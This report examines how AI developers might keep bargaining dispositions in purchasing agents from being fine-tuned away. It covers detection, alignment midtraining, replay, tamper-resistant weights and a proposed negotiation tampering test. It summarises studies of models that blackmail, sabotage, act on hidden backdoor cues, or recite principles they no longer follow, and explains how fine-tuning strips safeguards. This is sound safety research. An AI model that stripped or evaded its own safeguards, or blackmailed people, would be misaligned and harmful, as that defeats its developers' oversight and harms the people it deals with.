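Across four test settings, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. In one setting, both models in each pair trained on the same harmful requests, but one learned to comply and the other to refuse. The score separated them with an AUROC of 0.99, so it reflects how the model learned to reply and not just the topic. That is encouraging for bargaining, because a buyer can yield in one dialogue and hold firm in another over the same goods and prices.

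The method detects only the kinds of change it has references for. For models that misbehaved only after a hidden cue, the AUROC was 0.23, which is worse than guessing. Adding references with such cues raised it to 0.72. Bao and colleagues studied training on examples rather than rewards, in models with up to 32 billion weights.

Applying this to bargaining would require some reference models trained to yield and others trained to hold firm. Four to eight of each kind were enough in the original study, but the provider would have to train new ones for each base model. It is an open question whether a tendency to concede can be detected as clearly as harmful compliance.

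### Watching the agent at work

Once the agent is in use, the provider can observe situations that no probe covered, including any use of a hidden cue as it happens. Counting refusals each week is easy but can mislead. If the wholesaler's agent starts refusing less often, its suppliers may have begun to make better offers.

To check whether easier suppliers explain a drop in refusals, the provider can replay a random sample of the suppliers' opening messages to the original model. If the original refuses 60% of them and the customer's agent refused 30%, easier suppliers cannot explain the difference. The comparison works best for first replies, because the supplier's later messages depend on what the agent has already said.

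Real negotiations also contain prices and plans that customers want to keep private. When Microsoft evaluates a fine-tuned model, it records only whether the customer may deploy it. A monitor for bargaining could similarly keep the counts and delete the text, but the provider would then have no transcripts to show a customer who disputed the result.

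## Teaching the disposition earlier so that it lasts

Screening data and testing models don't make a disposition harder to train away. A developer that trains its own models can also try to make the disposition last by teaching it before the model learns to act as an assistant. It can add documents about the desired behaviour to pretraining or to midtraining, a later stage that also uses large volumes of documents but still comes before assistant training. For the purchasing agent, these might be invented memos, trade reports and stories in which AI buyers turn down opening prices and never carry out threats, with their reasons explained.

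The hope is that habits formed this early will outlast those added at the end of training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues as evidence that what a model learns in pretraining is hard to remove later.

### Why early lessons might last

One proposed reason is the sheer amount of pretraining data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that further fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a compressed record of everything it trained on. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

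loss of fit ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as safety training, training on new data should worsen the model's fit to the safety data roughly 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

To test this, Ji and colleagues trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models given more of the safe examples started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion weights. By this account, adding more refusals at the end of training is not enough to make first-turn refusal last.

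The derivation treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, so it accounts for how much data the model saw but not for when the model saw it. Placing a few thousand bargaining documents early in training would not by itself make the behaviour they teach last.

Another explanation concerns which of a network's successive layers change. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, cite findings that fine-tuning mostly alters the later layers, which handle the situation at hand, and leaves the earlier ones largely unchanged. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds an argument from a simplified mathematical model, in which later training can only reuse internal features that already exist. A model trained early on the relevant material can build on features specific to it, while other models have to alter features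 that also support their general abilities. Neither explanation rules out that later training could change an early lesson by targeting it.

### Evidence that early lessons survive

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI could deceive people or seize power but chose not to. On questions with one acceptable and one harmful option, this model picked the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the extra documents. Both models then went through the same assistant training on over two million conversations. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the first model still picked the harmful option less often, 9% of the time compared with 34% for the second.

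The developer may not need to train a model from scratch. When the documents were added only in a final stage of one billion tokens, the model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time after assistant training, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout. But the assistant training mostly covered other risks, such as toxic requests, so little of it trained against what the documents had taught.

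Anthropic tried something similar on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training also encouraged good behaviour by rewarding harmlessness.

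Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on expectations from pretraining where its safety training has gaps. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Firms often choose their own names for their agents, so a developer should test a bargaining disposition under several names.

Model Spec Midtraining, a method from Li, Wichers and colleagues, trains a model on documents that explain its specification (the developer's account of how it should behave) before fine-tuning it on examples. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) retested the released models on scenarios that tempt an agent to do harm. One model misbehaved in 48% of cases after fine-tuning alone and in 3% when midtraining came first. For a newer model, midtraining lowered the rate only from 14% to 11%.

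Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, started earliest. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, in which an imagined assistant judged the text against a written constitution. A model with 3 billion weights that read these comments from the start of pretraining made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but a model that read them only at the end did not improve. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, late documents did work, possibly because they were closer to the test questions.

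Unlike most of this work, the study also trained the finished models on 60,000 unrelated chemistry samples. The models followed the constitution less well afterwards, but those taught it from the start still followed it better than the others. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, did not last. In one test, the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early teaching gave no clear protection.

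A bargaining disposition could behave like either of these. Declining to carry out a threat resembles a choice in a moral dilemma, while refusing a first demand looks more like the refusals that chemistry training weakened. None of these studies tested bargaining.

### Evidence that they fade

Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught compassion for animals to a model with 8 billion weights, using either documents or chat examples. The document version scored 77% on their test and the chat version 40%. After further training on 2,500 unrelated instruction samples, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both were about 52%. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the chat examples, so the document version's initial lead may be due more to the amount of text than to its format. The model had also been through assistant training before it was trained on the documents, whereas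 Tice and colleagues added their documents before assistant training.

The subject of the later training matters too. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training for general helpfulness significantly weakened compassion values learned in midtraining, while training on coding preserved them. This result also comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model. It suggests that developers may have less reason to worry about customers fine-tuning an agent on coding data than on data that trains general helpfulness.

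The most discouraging result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). Researchers trained a model similar to the commercial model o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, then gave it reasoning training in mathematics and coding. They trained another copy on documents about misbehaving AIs. The two copies still differed slightly on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent, they did not differ significantly from each other or from a model trained on neither set. The agent tests are more relevant here because an AI that bargains is acting as an agent. However, the documents were not about bargaining, and OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary.

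### A charter against profit

The main experiment by Baines and colleagues is the closest to bargaining. An AI dispatcher in an invented seafaring world receives price quotes from several crews and decides which crew gets each trading run. It does not haggle, but it does choose between a rule its developer taught it and its owner's profit. The rule is a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews and never mentions cost, while maximising profit means hiring the cheapest crew.

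The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion weights, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, or unrelated text. After general assistant training, each copy learned the task from 8,192 examples. In the basic version, every example was ambiguous because the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In one example, a run required a skill of 4, and Kest was both the only crew skilled enough and the cheapest. Kest cost 405 coins, and the next cheapest crew cost 510.

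The test then used runs where the two motives pointed to different crews. The table gives the share of choices that followed the charter:

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text, 190 million tokens | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% | 94% |
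| Profit, 190 million tokens | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, midtraining largely determined which motive the model acted on. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% when 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) were replaced with ones that favoured profit. That was only 8 percentage points above the copy with no charter documents. Increasing midtraining to a billion tokens raised the figure to 17%.

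The profit-trained copy changed less in response to charter examples, still choosing the cheapest crew 46% of the time. This may not generalise, because a smaller model with the same amount of profit midtraining switched to the charter in 78% of cases.

So few examples can have such a large effect because the other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. Those 8,028 taught the model how to do the task, while all the examples that distinguished between the motives favoured profit.

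The altered model also abandoned its rule more often as the fair choice grew more expensive, whereas the original charter-follower kept to the rule. A test with only small sums could miss this change, so a provider should probe the purchasing agent at several price levels.

Talking to the model would not have revealed the change either. Both versions recalled the charter's rules about equally well, recited them when asked how they would pick a crew, and were about as likely to put a fairness rule above profit in hypothetical cases. A developer that checks a bargaining disposition by asking the agent about its principles could approve an agent that no longer acts on them.

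Midtraining also generalised weakly to rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. The charter has seven rules for choosing a crew, and in one experiment the examples demonstrated only five. On the other two, the model followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% without charter midtraining. In a 12-billion-parameter model trained on ambiguous examples, charter-following rose from 22% to 65% when the midtraining documents included worked cases, but only to 37% when they gave descriptions alone. A developer teaching a surrogate goal should therefore include many specific threats and replies in its documents, as well as the principle.

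Training with rewards weakened the effect even when the rewards didn't contradict the charter. The researchers used rewards to train another model on the ambiguous task, where acting on either motive earned full marks. When the models answered without written reasoning, the charter-trained version followed the charter only about 8 points more often than the version without charter documents, and both mostly chose the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the charter-trained version sometimes quoted the charter but still hired the cheapest crew.

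Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. But the drop after 164 profit examples also occurred in two smaller models, with 12 and 27 billion weights.

### Ambiguous and contradicting data

The favourable and unfavourable results are fairly consistent if early teaching mainly affects how a model interprets later training that doesn't specify a motive. Early teaching protects much less against examples that contradict it. Long reasoning training and general helpfulness training can also weaken its effect without contradicting it outright.

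The remaining protection depends on what else the later data contains. Baines and colleagues repeated part of the Model Spec Midtraining work with about 10,000 fine-tuning examples, nearly all of which supported the specification. When 2% of them taught the opposite, the midtrained model misbehaved in 31% of cases, up from 6%. Without midtraining, the figure was 65%. At 20% opposing examples, the midtrained model misbehaved in 67% of cases, as often as a model with neither kind of training. Early teaching helped more here than in the charter experiment, probably because the other 98% of the examples reinforced it. A customer's data will seldom reinforce a bargaining default in this way.

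Early teaching would probably hold up better against persuasive dialogues than against friendly sales conversations. The dialogues that Sadab and colleagues used did not train the model to give money away, so a model that had learned early to protect its owner's money might have kept doing so. But if the wholesaler's friendly conversations show buyers accepting opening prices, they contradict the default directly, and a few hundred of them might be enough to remove it. The same goes for rewards that favour greed. Early teaching is therefore better suited to preventing accidental changes than to stopping a deployer who wants a different agent.

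### Replaying the original data

A developer can also replay some of the original training data during the new training. When Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 safety samples from the models' original assistant training into the 60,000 chemistry samples, the success rate of harmful requests stayed at about 2%. Replay also recovered most of the loss on values. It worked for every model, including those without early teaching, so a small amount of replay did more for jailbreak resistance than early teaching did.

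For the wholesaler, the same proportion would mean adding about 200 of the developer's own bargaining dialogues to 4,000 customer conversations. Replay may work less well here because the customer conversations may contradict those dialogues, whereas chemistry lessons do not contradict safety lessons. When Baines and colleagues gave their dispatcher equal numbers of charter and profit examples, each 10% of the data, midtraining lost most of its effect. Replay is therefore no substitute for rejecting data that teaches an agent to carry out threats.

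With hosted fine-tuning, a provider that developed the model already has the original data and runs the training, so it can add replay to every job. Customers still have to accept this commercially, since they may pay for the extra training and will get a model that follows their data a little less closely. The provider could replay examples of the fixed dispositions in every job and let customers leave out the examples about firmness on price. If another company hosts the model, the developer also has to share the original data with the host, and the host has to agree to use it.

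With open weights, the developer has to publish the data and each deployer has to choose to include it. A wholesaler that wants only a friendlier tone has good reason to include it, since it adds about 5% to the training and may prevent an expensive side effect. A firm that wants its agent to carry out threats will leave the data out, and might use it to train the opposite behaviour. Baines and colleagues made their opposing examples this way, by having Claude Opus 4.6 write a contrary answer to each of 9,963 published training questions. After automated checks, 9,199 were usable.

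## Hardening weights against later training

Replay protects a disposition only if whoever trains the model chooses to use it. A developer who cannot rely on that may try to change the weights before release so that later training has less effect. The aim is to increase tamper resistance, the degree to which a property of a model survives deliberate changes to its weights.

Researchers have tried to harden weights mainly to stop people from removing a model's refusals of harmful requests or giving it dangerous knowledge. They have simulated later training during safety training, disrupted the internal representations behind harmful answers, and left dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Leaving knowledge out has held up best, but it can't protect a bargaining habit that the developer wants the model to keep.

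### Simulating later training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. The developer then retrains copies of the model as an attacker might, and adjusts the original so that the retrained copies turn out safer. The goal is to find weights θ that minimise

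λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after one simulated retraining, and the average is over retrainings drawn at random from a set the developer has prepared. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is high when a retrained copy does what the developer wanted to prevent, and the retain loss, L_retain, is high when the original model loses ordinary ability. The two λ values set how much each term counts.

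The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = average of [prediction error on x + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

In this formula, x is a piece of harmless text, h_θ(x) is the list of numbers inside the network as it processes x, and h₀(x) is the same list before TAR began. The second part adds up the squared differences between the two lists. The formula therefore penalizes the model for predicting ordinary text badly and for processing it differently than it did before TAR.

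To see how a round of training works, suppose a single weight θ determines the probability σ(θ) that the purchasing agent declines to carry out a threat, where σ is the logistic function. At θ = 3, the agent declines 95% of the time. In the inner loop, the developer copies the model and trains the copy for 64 steps on data that a customer might use. Suppose this lowers θ to 1 in the copy, which then declines 73% of the time.

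In the outer loop, the developer measures the loss on the copy. If L_TR = −ln σ(θ), its slope at θ = 1 is −0.27, so raising θ would reduce the loss. The developer applies this correction to the original weight, together with a correction from the retain loss, and discards the copy. With a step size of 1, and leaving out the retain loss, θ rises from 3 to 3.27. After the same retraining, the agent would now decline 78% of the time.

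Ordinary safety training uses the slope at the original weight, which is only −0.05 because the agent already declines almost every time, so it would raise θ by less than a fifth as much. In this example the developer can only strengthen the default. A real network has billions of weights, so it may also have settings at which the same retraining does less damage, and repeated rounds search for them.

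The correction is approximate. Changing the original weights would also change how the 64 steps of retraining unfold, and calculating that effect may be impractical. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the retraining as a fixed shift in the weights. In each round, they average the corrections from the retrainings they sampled. They ran 750 rounds to keep the model from relearning missing knowledge and 100 to keep its refusals from being trained away.

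The choice of loss mattered a great deal. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's training error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error spike in the first few steps of retraining, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding the retrained copy for being uncertain about dangerous text worked better and eventually held the attacker back through all 64 steps. A developer hardening a bargaining disposition should therefore measure it at several points during retraining.

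The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The original model scored 70.5% on multiple-choice questions about biology potentially relevant to weapons, where guessing would score 25%. With TAR it scored 28.1%. The researchers then retrained it in 26 ways, most of them lasting 500 steps, and its average score rose only to 35.2%. Models protected by four other methods rose back to between 61% and 66%. But TAR also cut the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

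The gain for refusals was much smaller. Averaged across five kinds of retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training on the same model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. This result is more relevant to the purchasing agent because refusals are closer to bargaining than biology is. The researchers ran far fewer rounds for refusals, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

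TAR's protection also varied when the attacker trained an adapter instead of all the weights. This is a practical weakness for protecting bargaining behaviour, because adapters are the cheap and common way for customers to train models.

### Disrupting internal representations

Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, trains on a network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute. It keeps the activations for harmless examples as they were, but turns those for harmful examples until they are perpendicular to the originals. If an activation consisted of just two numbers, (3, 4), then (4, −3) would be perpendicular to it, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. After this training, little of the original information from harmful examples should reach the network's later layers.

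Circuit breaking can suppress harmful answers well until someone trains the model again. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and then trained the model on Wikipedia text. The protection quickly stopped working, even though the text was unrelated to the suppressed subject. In refusal tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, harmful requests succeeded 84.8% of the time against a retrained model with circuit breaking, compared with 72.5% for the version with ordinary refusal training.

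This is a serious failing for a developer worried about accidental changes. The wholesaler's sales conversations are closer to the protected behaviour than Wikipedia articles are, so they seem at least as likely to undo the protection.

### Leaving knowledge out

A developer who controls pretraining can keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text filtered to remove biology that is fairly harmless in itself but overlaps with knowledge useful for weapons.

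The filter first searched each document for terms from a list. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the text, were kept without further review. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all documents with two or more terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining data. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed these flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept those it judged acceptable. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

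The researchers tested the filtered models by training them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two H200 chips. The models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models that relied on safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge.

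The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

How well filtering works may depend on details of the filter. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found it ineffective in gpt-oss. Still, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call filtering one of the most durable defences now available. Their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues are more cautious about hardening a finished model, and report that fine-tuning on as few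 as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for removing knowledge.

### What outside tests found

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods last only several hundred steps when other teams test them. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a step can use many examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. Still, several individual methods did prove less durable in other teams' tests than first reported, and defences that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge or fluency.

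Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared many of these defences by retraining the models on dangerous biology until they scored 60% on a multiple-choice test. They repeated this at several learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. The table gives the average number of steps for two of the rates:

| Model | Lower rate | Higher rate |
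|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unprotected | 20 | 10 |
| Circuit breaking | 23 | 23 |
| TAR | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | Not reached in 510 | 126 |

TAR slowed the attacker, but 66 steps is far short of the 500 that most of the attacks in the original study used. The filtered model was the most durable of the four, scoring only 48% after 510 steps at the lower rate. At the higher rate, however, it reached the target in 126 steps, although its makers had reported resistance up to 10,000.

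The two tests of the filtered model differed, which could explain part of this. O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the list of options alone, whereas Rosati and colleagues used the ordinary test. A model might therefore have reached 60% partly by getting better at answering multiple-choice questions. Even so, anyone deciding whether to rely on a hardened model still needs to know who tested it and how widely they varied the training.

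### Slowing every kind of training

Rosati and colleagues also tried a defence of their own, which makes a model hard to train on anything. Training works by moving the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. If the surface curves sharply, large steps overshoot, so the trainer has to take small ones. In a simplified setting, the number of steps that guarantees a good result with the best standard method is

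steps ≈ √(2Ld² / ε)

where L is the sharpest curvature, d is the distance to the solution and ε is the error the trainer will accept. Raising L by a factor of 10,000 therefore makes training about 100 times longer.

The defence increases the curvature without changing the model's answers. The team could apply it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, in under 15 seconds. In tests on other models, benchmark scores changed by no more than about a percentage point. When someone tried to fine-tune a strongly protected model, its ability to predict text collapsed within a few dozen steps.

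The researchers also proved a limit on this defence and a broad class of similar ones. An attacker who knows enough about the method can restore normal training by making the model larger. The required increase in size is proportional only to the logarithm of the reduction in curvature the attacker needs, so a fairly small increase in size can undo even a very large increase in curvature.

For bargaining, a defence like this has much the same benefits and drawbacks as closing a fine-tuning service, except that a firm with a good engineer could get around it.

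### TamperBench

Teams have tested their defences with different data, scores and training settings, which makes the results hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test, *TamperBench*, and ran it on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened.

The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six were fine-tuning on harmful data, and one disturbed the model's internal activations while it ran. For each combination of model and method, a program tried 40 settings to find the most damaging one.

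Another language model scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The team counted a setting only if the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search could pick a model that complied with everything but was too damaged to be much use. For example, Qwen3-8B's score on the test fell from 59% to 18% under one kind of training without the limit.

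Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one method. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had highest scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so having more weights did not protect them.

The hardened models did little better. The published TAR model lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored about 18% on the ability test even before tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The team itself also applied seven defences to three models, but none of the defences resisted the full set of tampering methods while keeping the model useful.

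Two results are more encouraging for a developer who mainly fears accidents. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, lowered the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After harmful fine-tuning, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL. The team also tested a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and data that was 2% harmful examples. Booster, a method tuned for this attack, cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against full-strength training, scores stayed at 0.82 or higher.

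A customer's data often resembles the weaker attack, because only a few of its examples push against a default and most are unrelated to it. Hardening may therefore protect better against the wholesaler's mistake than against a firm that wants an agent to carry out threats. The large difference between the two models makes it hard to say how much better.

### Why knowledge is easier to protect

None of the studies cited here tested whether tamper-resistance methods can protect a bargaining disposition. These methods will probably work less well for that than for blocking dangerous knowledge.

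To change a model's disposition, an attacker only has to show it which of its existing behaviours to use. Restoring missing knowledge requires finding the information, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that data could become the main obstacle for attackers. The biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets behind tests like theirs cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain. Bargaining data is cheap by comparison, and Sadab and colleagues needed only 842 replies from a game between other models.

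O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small part of the training text. Propensities such as toxicity don't depend on such facts. The team tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

Examples of bargaining are spread through novels, emails, court records and online arguments, so developers can't exclude them by removing a small part of the training data. Even if they could, a deployer could put a negotiation manual in the agent's instructions, just as the researchers supplied passages about biology.

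Circuit breaking has a related problem, because it needs separate sets of good and bad examples. An agent may use much the same internal features to accept an excessive opening price as to accept a fair one, so disrupting the first behaviour could damage the second. Carrying out a destructive threat may be easier to isolate, but the developer would still have to leave the agent able to say that it will buy elsewhere.

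TAR can in principle protect any behaviour that a developer can score. The hard part is choosing which kinds of later training to simulate. Including training for lower opening bids may make the model harder to train for that purpose, which is a legitimate one for many customers. If the developer leaves it out, customers who later train the model to open lower may change the protected disposition as a side effect.

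Customers will notice if a hardened model resists their own training. At 16 examples a step, one pass over Sadab and colleagues' 842 replies takes 53 steps, and one pass over 4,000 sales conversations takes 250. Hardening that lasts several hundred steps could withstand training jobs of this size. But if it works by resisting all training on negotiation, the wholesaler will pay for 250 steps and get back much the same agent. The wholesaler may then train for longer or choose another model.

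### Protecting one disposition and leaving the rest trainable

A developer could try to harden only the dispositions that customers should not change. One way would be to extend the TAR objective so that it also rewards successful customer training:

λ_fixed · average of L_fixed(attack(θ)) + λ_task · average of L_task(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here L_fixed is high when a retrained copy has lost a fixed disposition, and L_task is high when the copy has failed to learn what the customer wanted. For the wholesaler, each inner loop would train a copy on friendly sales conversations. The developer would then check that the copy had learned the friendlier tone and still declined to carry out threats.

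The added term has a precedent in meta-learning, which is usually used to find starting weights from which a model can learn many new tasks quickly. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted it for TAR by reversing that aim for harmful tasks. The proposed extended objective would combine both aims, but none of the studies cited here tested it.

Hardening could work only where the model can learn the customer's task and still keep the disposition. If the customer's training data shows agents carrying out threats, learning the task means losing the disposition, and the λ values determine how much of each the model gives up.

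For a surrogate goal, a suitable L_fixed would be the squared difference between how often the retrained copy gives in to harmless threats and how often it gives in to harmful ones. A customer could then make the agent equally firmer or softer towards both kinds of threat without raising the loss.

An attacker would need to defeat even a good method only once. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for users with no expertise to download. Someone could likewise remove a surrogate goal and share the change as a small adapter. A defence that takes an expert a week to break would therefore protect the default from deliberate removal by others only until the expert published the adapter. It would still help against accidental changes, because a firm that doesn't want to remove the default has no reason to look for such an adapter.

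### A tampering test for negotiation

A developer can find out whether a bargaining disposition survives by adapting the design of Hossain and colleagues. Most of the parts carry over:

| TamperBench | Negotiation version |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies to dangerous requests | Change in a bargaining rate, such as how often the agent carries out a threat after a refusal |
| Fall of at most 10% on a test of knowledge and reasoning | The same limit, plus a limit on lost bargaining ability |
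| Fine-tuning on harmless or harmful examples | Ordinary customer jobs, training by reward, and deliberate overrides |
| Search over 40 settings for the worst case | The same search, followed by fresh games with the worst case |
| No measure of what the customer gained | A test of whether the model learned the customer's task |

The limit on lost ability should depend on which disposition is being tested. For threats, the developer could ignore any setting that reduces the share of workable deals the agent closes by more than 10%, which would exclude agents that had become confused. This rule would fail in a test of how often the agent walks away. An agent that walks away more often closes fewer deals, so the rule would exclude the settings the search is meant to find. For that disposition, the developer could test ability with questions about which offers beat the agent's alternatives.

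TamperBench's fine-tuning methods all train models on examples, but customers who want profitable agents may use reinforcement learning. The negotiation version should include training that rewards closing sales and getting a good price, as well as training on jobs with no apparent connection to prices, such as scheduling meetings.

Keeping the worst of 40 results tends to overstate the change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent's true concession rate is 50% under every setting, and the developer plays 100 games with each. Chance gives each measured rate a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the highest of the 40 will be about 61% on average, and the developer would see an 11-point change that did not exist. Playing a few hundred new games with the selected model, and reporting only those, removes this bias.

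The search is expensive but manageable for a large developer. Nine methods with 40 settings each produce 360 retrained models, and playing 100 games with each model takes 36,000 games. To save money, the developer could run the full search only for fixed dispositions, where a single successful override matters. For adjustable ones, it could try a few typical customer training jobs and report the average change, so customers know what to expect from their own training.

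The last row of the table prevents a model that cannot learn anything from getting a perfect score. If the wholesaler's training leaves the agent's refusal to carry out threats intact but also fails to make the agent friendlier, the developer has blocked training in general rather than protected that one disposition. Reporting both results would let customers see the difference before they commit to a model.

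Someone other than the developer should choose at least some of the retraining methods. TAR's developers added new attacks whenever they found one that broke an early version, but other teams still found settings that defeated it much sooner than the original results suggested. Retraining tests are rare even for better-known risks. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harmful purposes.

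## Deciding whether to release the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every control that depends on hosting the model, and hardening the weights beforehand only makes an override more laborious. This suggests an argument against counting on any bargaining disposition in an open model:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model.
2. Retraining is cheap.
3. Some deployers gain by changing how the agent bargains.
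4. The developer cannot take a released model back.

If all of this is true, the disposition lasts only where deployers want it or leave it alone. Most deployers could fall into one of those groups, but the argument doesn't show how many do.

### Ability and cost

Anyone who holds the weights can almost certainly retrain the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make this laborious. They add that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a model that resists thousands of training steps.

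Modifying an open model also takes less skill than it used to, at least when the aim is to remove refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, that were modified to stop refusing harmful requests. About 89 new ones appeared each month until late 2025, when a free tool reduced the work to a single command. Over the next four and a half months, about 338 appeared each month.

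To change how an agent bargains, a firm needs examples or a reward suited to its trade, and it has to test the new agent before trusting it with a budget. Staff time will probably cost more than computing, so the change is cheap for a firm with many negotiations but less clearly so for a small shop.

### What an override earns

Whether deployers gain depends on what other deployers do, which a small game can show. All its numbers are invented. Two agents meet to divide 100 points. Two soft agents split them evenly. A hard agent gets 70 from a soft one, which keeps 30. Two hard agents fail to agree and get nothing. The developer ships every agent soft, and each deployer can make its own agent hard without anyone seeing. If a share h of agents is hard and agents meet at random, the average payoffs are

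soft agent: 50(1 − h) + 30h = 50 − 20h

hard agent: 70(1 − h) + 0h = 70 − 70h

When every agent is soft, a deployer that overrides the default gains 20 points per meeting. As more deployers do so, hard agents meet each other more often and the gain shrinks. If h is the share of agents that are hard, the gain disappears when 50 − 20h = 70 − 70h, which gives h = 0.4. At that point 16% of meetings fail, and both kinds of agent average 42 points. Everyone, including the deployers that overrode the default, is worse off than when all the agents were soft, but a single deployer that switched back would gain nothing.

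If an override costs c points per meeting, the hard share becomes (20 − c)/50:

| Cost of an override per meeting | Hard agents | Failed meetings | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 46 |
| 20 or more | 0% | 0% | 50 |

A developer can therefore do some good without making an override impossible. At a cost of 10 points, three-quarters of the failed meetings disappear. But a deployer pays for retraining once and uses the result many times, so the firms that bargain most have the strongest reason to retrain. If a point is worth $1 and an override costs $10,000, a firm with 1,000 negotiations pays $10 for each, and a firm with 10,000 pays $1.

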